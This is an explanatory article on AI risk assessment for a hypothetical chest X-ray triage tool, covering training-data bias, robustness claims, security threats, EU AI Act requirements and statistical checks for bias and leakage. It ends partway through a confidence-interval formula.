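# Assessing training data, robustness and information security in AI system risk assessment

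## What the assessment examines and the terms it uses

An AI system risk assessment is a structured examination of what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the risk left after protective measures is acceptable. Most of its vocabulary comes from product safety, where engineers have long asked the same questions about machinery and medical devices. But much of an AI system's behaviour comes from data rather than rules written by a programmer, so an assessor can't find out what the system will do by reading its code. The technical checks therefore examine how the training data differs from the cases the system meets, how the system behaves when inputs or conditions change, and how well it is protected against attackers.

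### A hypothetical X-ray tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that flags urgent chest X-rays. The tool and its figures are hypothetical. It reads 100,000 X-rays a year, of which 2,000 show an urgent finding such as a collapsed lung, and it moves each scan it flags to the top of the radiologist's queue.

Some of the scans come from fixed machines in an X-ray room, and others come from portable machines that staff wheel to patients who are too ill to move. Portable machines produced 10% of scans at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but they produce 40% at the hospital that uses the tool. The tool detects 95% of urgent findings on fixed-machine scans and 85% on portable ones.

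For simplicity, this example assumes that urgent findings are equally common on both kinds of scan. In a real hospital they may well be more common on portable scans, since sicker patients get those, and the numbers below would then be worse. With the training hospitals' mix of machines, the tool would detect 94% of urgent findings. With the new hospital's mix, the same tool, unaltered, detects 91%, so it misses 180 a year instead of 120.

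A tool may plausibly do worse on portable chest X-rays, because they can be harder to read. Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, ran two commercial tools on the same 1,707 chest X-rays from a Turkish university hospital and used CT scans to confirm the findings. Portable scans made up 19% of the X-rays but accounted for 46% of the pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) that showed on CT and that radiologists could not make out on the X-ray. Some of that excess may be because patients who need a portable scan have more effusions. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, however, reports no significant difference in its model's performance between 4,165 portable scans and 1,728 from fixed units. That model was weak on both, scoring about 0.68 on a scale where guessing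 earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1, so its accuracy had little room to fall. An assessor therefore can't tell whether a particular tool has this gap unless someone measures it.

### How a model learns from data

The model is the part of the tool that learns. It is a mathematical construct that turns new input into a prediction. It receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, combines them with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and produces a score for how likely the scan is to show something urgent.

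Before training, the model's scores are useless. During training, developers feed the model scans that radiologists have already labelled as urgent or not. A formula called the loss function measures how far each score is from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. After many rounds, the developers usually freeze the parameters, though some models keep learning after release. They also pick a threshold above which a score raises a flag.

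This procedure doesn't define a collapsed lung for the model, so any pattern that lowers the error can end up in the parameters, whether or not it has to do with disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes how this can go wrong inside a single hospital. Neural networks could distinguish portable scans taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards with 100% accuracy. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archived emergency scans had inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia rates also differed between the departments. A model could therefore improve its pneumonia score by recognising the scanner, but this would stop working in the next hospital. The researchers noticed the markings only when they looked through the images by hand.

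The same mechanism explains why models tend to perform worse on rare cases. If training weights all scans equally, a group that supplies 10% of them has about a tenth of the influence on the parameters, and training fits them mostly to the other 90%.

### The model and the system around it

Hospitals use the model as part of a tool that also includes the feed that delivers images, the software that reorders the queue and the network that connects them. The tool depends on X-ray machines and on radiologists who act on its flags. Regulators from several jurisdictions align their approaches through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) therefore uses "model" for the mathematical part and "AI-enabled medical device" for the product that contains it.

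The distinction matters because a system can fail even when its model works well. The image feed might drop some portable scans, the queue software might fail to show a flag, or radiologists who have come to trust the tool might slow down on scans it doesn't flag. Testing the model on a folder of stored images would catch none of these problems. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main difficulties of its field: failures can arise from interactions between components, and it is then unclear whether tests of the model support any conclusion about the whole system.

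The harm from a model's error also depends on how the model is used. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) gives the example of software that searches health records for signs of prediabetes. Clinicians review the patients it flags and aren't told about the others, so a patient who scores below the threshold may get no decision at all. A miss by the X-ray tool does less harm because a radiologist still reads every unflagged scan eventually, but the harm increases with the length of the queue.

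### Risk and its parts

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, defines the basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone or something to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place.

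CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard written to support the EU AI Act, extends protection beyond health and safety to fundamental rights. AI assessments therefore need to define a hazardous situation as one that exposes people, property or rights to a source of harm.

The hazard in a physical product is often something like heat or voltage, but in software it is usually information that is wrong, late or missing. If a portable scan shows a collapsed lung but the software scores it just below the threshold, the hazard is the missing flag. The hazardous situation is a patient with a collapsed lung waiting in the ordinary queue, and the harm occurs if the patient deteriorates before anyone looks at the scan. A radiologist may happen to open it ten minutes later, in which case there is no harm. A detection rate of 85% is therefore not enough to state the risk, because it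 leaves out the chance that someone catches the error in time and how bad the outcome is if nobody does.

Suppose the hospital now requires a radiologist to read every portable scan within an hour, whether or not the tool flags it. The tool misses as many findings as before, but those misses harm fewer patients. The risk that remains under the new rule is the residual risk. Somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable, since the standards don't settle this. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no levels, while ISO/IEC base tolerable risk on the current values of society.

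### The three technical targets

Training-data deviation is any gap between the data a system was trained on and the cases it handles in use. The term covers dataset bias, a systematic error in how people selected, measured or labelled the data. It also covers distribution shift, in which the data in use later comes to differ statistically from training data that was originally sound.

The X-ray tool's move from 10% to 40% portable scans is distribution shift. The training data accurately represented the training hospitals, but the new hospital is different. If the developers had thrown out half the portable scans because they were tedious to label, that would have been dataset bias, and it would have hurt patients even in the training hospitals. Shift can also occur within the same hospital. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from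 a US study of AI testing for the Air Force, mentions dirt on sensors and updates to sensor software as possible causes.

Robustness is the ability to keep specified acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change. To be testable, a robustness claim must name the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion, which is the threshold a result must meet. For example, a claim might say that the tool still detects a stated minimum share of urgent findings on portable scans with a stated amount of image noise. That minimum share is the acceptance criterion. The assessor sets it before testing so that nobody can fit it to the result. Passing the test shows nothing about other disturbances, so a tool that copes with noise may still fail on blur. Owotogbe and colleagues stress this limit when they call robustness condition-specific.

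Information security is the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality concerns who can read data or models, integrity concerns who can alter them, and availability concerns who can make them unusable. For the X-ray tool, an outsider might breach confidentiality by recovering patients' scans from the training set. Someone might breach integrity by tampering with the model file, or disrupt availability by taking the server offline so that the tool could not flag any scans.

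Some attacks on AI systems don't require a break-in. An adversarial input is one designed to make the system fail, such as an X-ray with faint changes that no radiologist would notice. Poisoning is tampering with training data or a pre-trained model so that the finished model misbehaves. Since no system can withstand every attacker, a security test starts from a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The National Academies judge that traditional threats, such as software flaws, insiders and network attacks, often outweigh those specific to AI.

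### One wrong output, several possible causes

The three targets overlap, most clearly on adversarial inputs. Owotogbe and colleagues count resistance to these inputs as a form of robustness, while IMDRF's 2026 draft mentions them under both robustness and cybersecurity. An assessment can put the test for adversarial inputs under either heading, as long as someone runs it.

Training data, robustness and security problems are harder to tell apart once something has gone wrong. If the tool misses a collapsed lung on a portable scan, the cause might be that portable scans were rare in training, that the machine's detector has worn out and adds noise, or that an attacker changed some of the training labels. The radiologist would see the same error in each case. The National Academies even define a single category, "AI corruption", for both deliberate and unintentional interference, because an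 attack, heavy rain and a hardware fault can all degrade the same output. The category is sensible for describing the damage but less useful for repairing it, since each cause needs its own test and remedy.

| Cause of the missed finding | Test that would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few portable scans in training | Compare detection rates on portable and fixed-machine scans | Collect more portable scans and retrain |
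| Noise from a worn detector | Add measured amounts of noise to good scans and watch the detection rate | Repair the detector, reject poor images, or train on noisy ones |
| Labels altered by an attacker | Trace where the data came from and compare them with a trusted copy | Remove the altered data, retrain, and close the way in |

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is organised on this principle. It has separate entries for unrepresentative data, poisoning, data drift and hardware failure, each describing the damage and the countermeasures.

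IMDRF's 2026 draft warns that people may mistake poisoning for natural drift in performance. The usual response to drift is to retrain on recent data, but if an attacker has tampered with those data, retraining builds the tampering into the next version.

### Who assesses, and when

The provider is the company that develops the X-ray tool and sells it under its own name. The deployer is the hospital that uses it. The assessor carries out the assessment and may be the provider's staff, an outside auditor, a certification body or a public authority. Assessors differ in how much of the system they can see, which limits what each can conclude.

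Assessment isn't a single examination before the sale. IMDRF's 2026 draft divides a device's life into eight steps, and the checks fall at different points along them:

- In planning and design, the provider sets the acceptance criteria.
- In data collection, and then in model building, the assessor looks for dataset bias and controls who can touch the data.
- Verification and validation is the main occasion for robustness tests and simulated attacks.
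- At deployment, the provider and the hospital try the tool on the hospital's own past scans.
- Operations and monitoring, together with periodic studies of real-world performance, should pick up distribution shift and signs of tampering.
- Retirement ends the cycle, and stored patient data still need protection then.

Under medical-device rules, the manufacturer is legally responsible for monitoring after the sale, but according to the draft, it may depend on the hospital to collect much of the data. This division can be awkward, as in the X-ray example, where the provider knows that 10% of the training scans were portable and the hospital knows that 40% of its own scans are. Only someone with both figures and the separate detection rates can see the drop from 94% to 91%, and that person needs to check again whenever the hospital changes its machines or the provider updates the model.

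## Turning legal requirements into claims that can be tested

An assessor who finds that the X-ray tool detects 91% of urgent findings at the new hospital, rather than 94%, still needs something to judge that figure against. In the European Union, the starting point is the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its main technical requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as some kinds of biometric identification. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system covered by those laws is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Suppose the X-ray tool is a medical device that needs such an assessment.

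The act requires the tool to be acceptably safe, robust and secure, and to be based on representative data, but it gives no figures, so someone has to turn its wording into claims that a test could prove wrong.

### What Articles 9, 10 and 15 require

The amended wording is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 10* and *Article 15*, three pages of its online edition of the act.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. For example, a hospital might misuse the X-ray tool by no longer reading the scans it hasn't flagged. The provider must then take measures against the risks and revise its estimates with data collected after the sale. It must judge the residual risk acceptable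 for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

Article 9 also requires providers to test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Providers are therefore legally required to set acceptance criteria before testing. However, the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, a shortage of radiologists makes every missed flag more dangerous, but the provider can't fix the shortage by changing the system's design.

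Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors and as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose. The provider must check the data for harmful biases and gaps, and take account of the setting where people will use the system. Training data with 10% portable scans may therefore be good enough for one declared purpose but not for another. If the provider sells the tool for any hospital, it has to consider hospitals where the share is 40%. The article doesn't specify how closely the data must match the setting.

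Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. The 2026 amendment moved the permission to process such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers. The hospital could therefore compare the tool's misses across ethnic groups among its own patients, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It would also have to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards.

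Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both internal and in its surroundings. Backup systems are one accepted way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. Suppose the X-ray tool retrained itself on radiologists' reports, and the radiologists had begun to skim unflagged scans. Scans with findings that both the tool and the radiologists missed would enter the new training data labelled as normal.

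For cybersecurity, Article 15 requires a system to resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must cover poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A provider that tests adversarial inputs as part of its robustness testing should therefore also include the results in its security file. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaches these requirements may be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

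### When the requirements apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I laws, such as the X-ray tool. Lawmakers said they postponed the requirements because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

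Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of this regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The official text, which is the better authority, gives later dates. Parliament took its position on 16 June, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed on 8 July, the date the regulation carries. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

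If a system is on the market before the date set for it, the act applies only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model rather than the individual unit, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of the X-ray tool in July 2028 can go on selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

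Medical devices may also face fewer requirements. The Commission can limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. The remaining requirements become part of the ordinary medical-device assessment. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products before sale, can examine them if it has shown the necessary competence. Similarly, a system that falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

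### Which standards exist

The EU expects many providers to show compliance by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's answers on AI standardisation, once a reference to a standard appears in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that complies with the standard meets the matching legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Publication by the standards bodies alone doesn't create this presumption, because the Commission first checks whether the standard reflects the law.

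The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They then announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Faster drafting has a drawback if fewer people can follow it. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

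By October 2026, only EN 18286, the standard on providers' quality management systems, had legal effect. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg, already listed it as published. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on a Spanish engineering site. The remaining standards were still in development. In May, CEN-CENELEC had sent the risk management draft and the cybersecurity draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), to national members for enquiry, the stage at which they comment on a text.

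| Subject | Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, with a reference in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, submitted for enquiry in May |
| Dataset quality | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned number) | Project dated August |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned number) | Project dated August |
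| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, submitted for enquiry in May |

Anyone looking for the robustness standard could easily open the wrong document. A robustness guide from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, cites prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness", but the Luxembourg list uses that number for transparency. The project register of DIN, the German standards institute, resolves the conflict. It lists robustness as Part 5 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* and accuracy as Part 4, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. Its entry for Part 2 is still titled "Accuracy and robustness" but describes transparency. The drafters evidently moved accuracy and robustness out of Part 2 into separate parts, and the old title remained.

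A project that starts in August is unlikely to meet a target set for the end of that year. The finished text also may not specify what an X-ray tool must achieve. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as not specific to any sector, and the robustness part may well be the same.

Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements. Until those standards or specifications exist, manufacturers cannot use self-assessment under these laws for products with high-risk AI.

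International documents fill part of the gap. Engineers can already use the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. But an international standard gives no presumption of compliance unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised one, and its aims may differ from the law's. For example, the Commission asked for a new quality management standard because the goals and definitions of the existing ISO/IEC 42001 didn't match the act. In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes trustworthy AI through characteristics such as reliability, safety, security and resilience. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that neither this framework nor the AI Act is a working specification for a robustness audit.

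### The dispute over "appropriate"

A tester must decide what "appropriate" means before failing a system for falling short of it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) extends the criticism to the planned standards. In its request for those standards, the Commission recognised that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from, depending on the system's purpose. The planned standards are meant to cover every sector and don't yet offer that detail.

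The reply is that no single threshold could suit every system. An X-ray tool and a tool that sorts job applications face different disturbances, and their errors do different kinds of harm. *Lost in Vagueness* largely agrees, arguing that robustness depends on which aspects of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. The use case, the data and the model determine which disturbances matter, and therefore which tests and metrics are appropriate. The paper proposes standards in several layers that take this context into account.

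The reply is right about numbers, but under Article 9 the provider defines the thresholds, and it has an interest in choosing ones its product will pass. Suppose the provider of the X-ray tool promises that it will detect at least 90% of urgent findings. At the new hospital the tool passes, with 91%. If the provider had promised 90% on each kind of machine, the same tool would fail, because it detects only 85% on portable scans. The provider could set either criterion in advance and call it appropriate. The second is better here because the average hides the lower detection rate for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A standard could therefore be useful without setting a universal number, for instance by requiring separate results wherever the provider has reason to expect a difference between groups of cases.

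### Writing a claim for the X-ray tool

An assessor can avoid much of this vagueness by writing a claim that specifies the system boundary, operating conditions, disturbances, metric, acceptance criterion and exclusions. For the X-ray tool, the claim might read as follows:

> Version 3 of the tool, at its current threshold and with the hospital's image feed and queue software, flags at least 90% of urgent findings on fixed-machine scans and at least 90% on portable scans. It flags no more than 5% of scans without an urgent finding. The claim applies to chest X-rays of adults at this hospital, with image noise up to the highest level its engineers measure on any machine in service. It does not cover children, blurred images, other models of X-ray machine or deliberate attacks.

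The system boundary runs from when a machine sends the image to when the flag appears in the queue. If the image feed loses a scan of a collapsed lung, that counts as a miss even though the model never received it. The claim specifies the version and threshold because changing either could alter the result. How radiologists respond to a flag is outside the boundary and needs a separate study.

The operating conditions leave out the 40% share of portable scans because the claim sets a separate minimum for each kind of machine. If the share rose to 60%, the overall detection rate would fall, but the claim could still hold as long as the portable scans stayed similar. The claim would need a new test if the hospital bought different machines.

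The disturbance is image noise up to a measured maximum. A promise that the tool will withstand "realistic noise" would be useless, because the provider could dismiss any noise that made the tool fail as unrealistic.

The metric has two parts because a tool that flagged every scan would detect 100% of urgent findings but be useless. Of the hospital's 100,000 scans a year, 98,000 show nothing urgent, so the 5% limit allows up to 4,900 false flags. The assessor also has to decide how to establish which scans show urgent findings. Two radiologists who haven't seen the tool's flags could judge the scans, or CT scans could serve as the reference for patients who had them.

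The acceptance criterion needs to allow for chance, which is one way to read the "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9. The hospital has about 800 urgent findings a year on portable scans. If the tool detects 680 of them, or 85%, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the tool clearly falls short of 90%. With only 50 urgent scans, the margin would be about 10 points, and the assessor couldn't tell an 85% tool from a 90% one. A strict criterion would require the whole range within the margin of error to lie above 90%. On 800 scans, the tool would have to detect about 736, or 92%.

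The 90% figure would allow 80 misses a year on portable scans, compared with 120 now. Somebody has to decide whether the harm from 80 misses is acceptable.

Exclusions show the buyer what the evidence doesn't cover, but a provider can use them to leave out bad results. The X-ray tool would pass if the claim excluded portable scans. That exclusion would be honest if the provider sold the tool only for fixed machines, but the hospital would then have no supported claim for 40% of its scans. The hospital's one-hour reading rule for portable scans reduces the harm from misses but doesn't make a claim that includes those scans true.

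### What the assessor can see

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access, and each supports different conclusions.

With black-box access, the assessor can send inputs to the system and observe its outputs. This is enough to test the claim about the X-ray tool, because the assessor can run the hospital's stored scans through it, add measured noise and count the flags. A hospital that buys a finished tool will often have only black-box access. But black-box tests can't rule out failures on untested inputs, and they give only indirect evidence of why a failure happened.

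White-box access also gives the assessor the model's parameters and intermediate calculations. The assessor can then calculate which small changes to an image would change the score most, instead of searching by trial and error. The intermediate calculations may also help reveal whether the model relies on a scanner's text markings rather than on the lungs. But the parameters don't record where the training scans came from, so the assessor couldn't read from them that, for example, 10% of the scans were portable.

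Article 10 is about how the provider collected and examined its data, so an assessor can hardly judge compliance with it from the model alone. The assessor needs outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, data and the provider's internal test results. Those results may also show that an earlier version failed on portable scans. This material depends on honest and complete records, and even perfect records can't show that the installed tool behaves as they describe, so the assessor still has to run it.

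The law supports some of this access. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, a provider's technical documentation must give notified bodies the information they need to assess compliance. Small and medium-sized companies may submit a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. If a provider builds its system on another company's model, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will get. That duty doesn't cover most components that third parties release publicly under a free and open-source licence. If the X-ray tool contains a free image-recognition component, its provider may have no right to find out what data went into it, which would leave the assessor without that information too.

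### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

A test produces observations, such as 680 flags on 800 urgent portable scans. An audit has to judge whether all the available evidence is good enough to support the claim, and the limits of that support. Owotogbe and colleagues studied what a method for such audits should include. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them, then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement.

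The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81% of their 5,504 ratings, and the researchers classed 41 of the 43 requirements as strongly supported. In response to the 586 written comments, the researchers changed some of the wording and added a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains. The new requirement addresses the problem of the free component inside the X-ray tool, but the practitioners never rated it.

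The high level of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. People readily endorse sensible items on a list when they give up nothing by doing so, but a real audit has limited time, money and access. The search was also narrow because it required terms for practitioners and for interviews or surveys. The researchers acknowledge that this could have excluded relevant studies, and purely technical work on robustness tests seems especially likely to be missing. They also have not tried the requirements in real audits, so it is still unknown whether an auditor who followed all 44 would catch more unreliable systems than one who didn't.

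## Examining training data for bias

If an audit finds that the X-ray tool detects 95% of urgent findings on scans from fixed machines but 85% on scans from portable ones, the assessor still has to find the cause so that the provider can fix it. The training data is a sensible place to look first. The assessor should start with the records of how the data was assembled, since most of the later calculations depend on them.

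### Where the data came from

Provenance is the recorded history of a dataset. For the X-ray tool, it includes the hospitals that supplied scans, the dates and machines, the rules for excluding scans, and a log of everything the developers later did to the images. European law also requires the provider to account for the original purpose of personal data, as AESIA (2025) explains in its guide to data governance. That purpose can affect the quality of the data. If a hospital recorded diagnoses for billing, its codes may reflect the payment rules more than what the X-rays show.

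The assessor's main calculation is a count of the scans that remain after each step of preparation, done separately for each kind of machine. Suppose the hospitals that supplied the training data had 200,000 scans in their archives, of which 20,000 came from portable machines. If a step that removes "poor-quality images" cut the portable scans by half but removed no others, the portable share would fall from 10% to about 5%. The assessor would have found a dataset bias and the rule that caused it.

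ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European telecommunications standards body, offers a lineage score for such records, which is the percentage of critical data elements with a fully documented history. Even with a score of 95%, the undocumented 5% might include the exclusion rule. Complete records can also be wrong, so the assessor should trace a sample of scans back to the hospitals' own archives and check separately for deliberate tampering.

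### Composition against the intended population

The next comparison is between the training data and the cases the provider intends the system to handle. For any group of cases, the representation ratio is:

**representation ratio = group's share of the training data ÷ group's share of the intended population**

A ratio of 1 means the group is as common in the training data as in use, though the law sets no minimum ratio. For portable scans at the new hospital, the ratio is 10% ÷ 40%, or 0.25, and for fixed-machine scans it is 90% ÷ 60%, or 1.5.

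A low ratio shows the assessor where to test but doesn't prove that the tool performs badly there, partly because it doesn't reflect absolute numbers. If 2% of scans show an urgent finding, the 20,000 portable scans include only about 400 urgent ones, compared with 3,600 from fixed machines. A training set ten times as large would have the same ratio but 4,000 urgent portable scans. To find out whether 400 is enough, the provider can retrain the model with 100, 200 and 400 urgent portable scans and plot the detection rate each time. If the rate is still rising at 400, more portable scans would probably help.

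The assessor should also count combinations of attributes. Scans of women and portable scans might each make up an acceptable share of the training data even if it contains hardly any portable scans of women.

### Label quality and agreement

A model learns whatever its labels teach, including their mistakes. To check them, the assessor has a second radiologist label a sample of scans without seeing the first set of labels. The simple percentage of agreement is misleading when urgent findings are rare, because two people who call nearly everything normal will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

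**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)**

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two radiologists each mark 20 of 1,000 scans as urgent, but only 10 scans appear in both sets. They agree on 980 scans, so pₒ is 0.98. The agreement expected by chance is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.961, so kappa is about 0.49. Each radiologist considers normal half of the scans that the other marks as urgent, so a detection rate of 95% measured against one radiologist's labels would mean much less than it seems.

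The assessor should calculate kappa separately for portable scans, because worse labels there could explain some of the ten-point gap. Kappa also depends on how common the finding is, which makes values from different hospitals hard to compare.

Two people can also agree on a label and both be wrong. Where a better reference exists, such as a CT scan, the assessor can calculate the share of labels that match it, which is how ETSI defines label accuracy. Some labels have no such reference. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, imagines a tool that learns to screen job applicants from past hires. If employers used to discriminate against one group, a model trained on accurate hiring records could still learn to repeat that discrimination, and no agreement statistic would reveal the problem.

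### Proxies for protected traits

Developers sometimes delete a protected trait, such as sex or ethnicity, to stop a model from using it, but other features may carry the same information. The census dataset that ETSI used in one of its trials has a column for sex and another for family relationship, with values that include "husband" and "wife". If developers deleted the sex column, the relationship column would still show the sex of many married people.

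To look for proxies, the assessor trains a second model to predict the protected trait from the remaining features, which requires knowing the trait for at least a sample of people. If the model does clearly better than guessing, those features still contain information about the trait. The original system may not use that information, so the assessor also has to compare the system's outputs across the groups.

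Facebook's job advertisements show why that second comparison matters. Napolitano recounts that the campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements that didn't target either sex. In France, women made up 93% of the audience for preschool-teacher jobs and 6% for mechanic jobs. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the delivery algorithm discriminated, and France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion that October. Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling and argued that its algorithms find the people most interested in an advertisement. The figures don't show which features stood in for sex, but a regulator didn't need to know that to find the outcome discriminatory.

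### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only in a particular dataset, such as the scanner markings in the pneumonia study described earlier. The main experiment in that study (Zech et al., 2018) is still a good one for assessors to copy.

"Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs" (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia was present on about 34% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Because of this difference, knowing only which of the two institutions a scan came from was enough to predict pneumonia with an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5. A neural network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.93 on new scans from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on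 scans from Indiana University.

That drop could have had many causes, so the researchers changed one thing at a time. When they sampled the training data so that pneumonia was equally common at both institutions, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the institutions it was trained on. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score rose at those institutions but not in Indiana. It had evidently improved its score by recognising which institution each case came from.

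An assessor of the X-ray tool can run similar checks with the scans and a record of each one's hospital, department, machine and date:

- Predict the label from those records alone. A good score means that a shortcut is available.
- Black out the lungs and run the tool again. If it still separates urgent scans from the rest, it is using something outside the lungs.
- Test on scans from a hospital where the suspected shortcut doesn't predict disease, and see how far performance falls.

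The first check only covers recorded features, and the second misses shortcuts inside the lung area. For example, a chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model may learn to spot drains instead of the condition. It would then do well on patients whom doctors have already treated and badly on untreated patients, who are the ones it needs to flag. Scans from new hospitals offer some protection against unsuspected shortcuts, but a drain looks much the same everywhere, so someone who knows the clinical work has to think of this one.

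### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. The most obvious case is the same image appearing in both sets, but two X-rays of the same patient, one in each set, can do similar damage. The National Institutes of Health collection contains 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, so a random split by image would put many patients in both sets.

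The assessor needs patient identifiers and the exact list of scans in the training and test sets. The assessor first counts how many test patients also appear in the training set, then searches for copied scans, including cropped or resized ones that an exact comparison would miss. Finally, the assessor removes the overlap and measures performance again.

Suppose that 20% of the urgent portable scans in a test set belong to patients whose scans were also in training, and that the tool detects all of those because it has effectively memorised them. If it detects 85% of the rest, the measured detection rate will be 88%. Leakage nearly always makes a system look better than it is, so a provider that can't supply patient identifiers can't rule out that its results are inflated.

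### Performance by subgroup

The checks so far look for causes. Measuring performance separately for each group shows whether those causes have led to a difference that matters. The true-positive rate is the share of real urgent findings that the tool detects, and the gap between two groups is:

**gap = TPR(fixed) − TPR(portable) = 95% − 85% = 10 percentage points**

An assessor who measures these rates on a sample has to allow for chance. Suppose the tool detects 85 of 100 urgent portable scans. The Wilson interval gives the range of true detection rates that are reasonably compatible with this result. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of urgent scans and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

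**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

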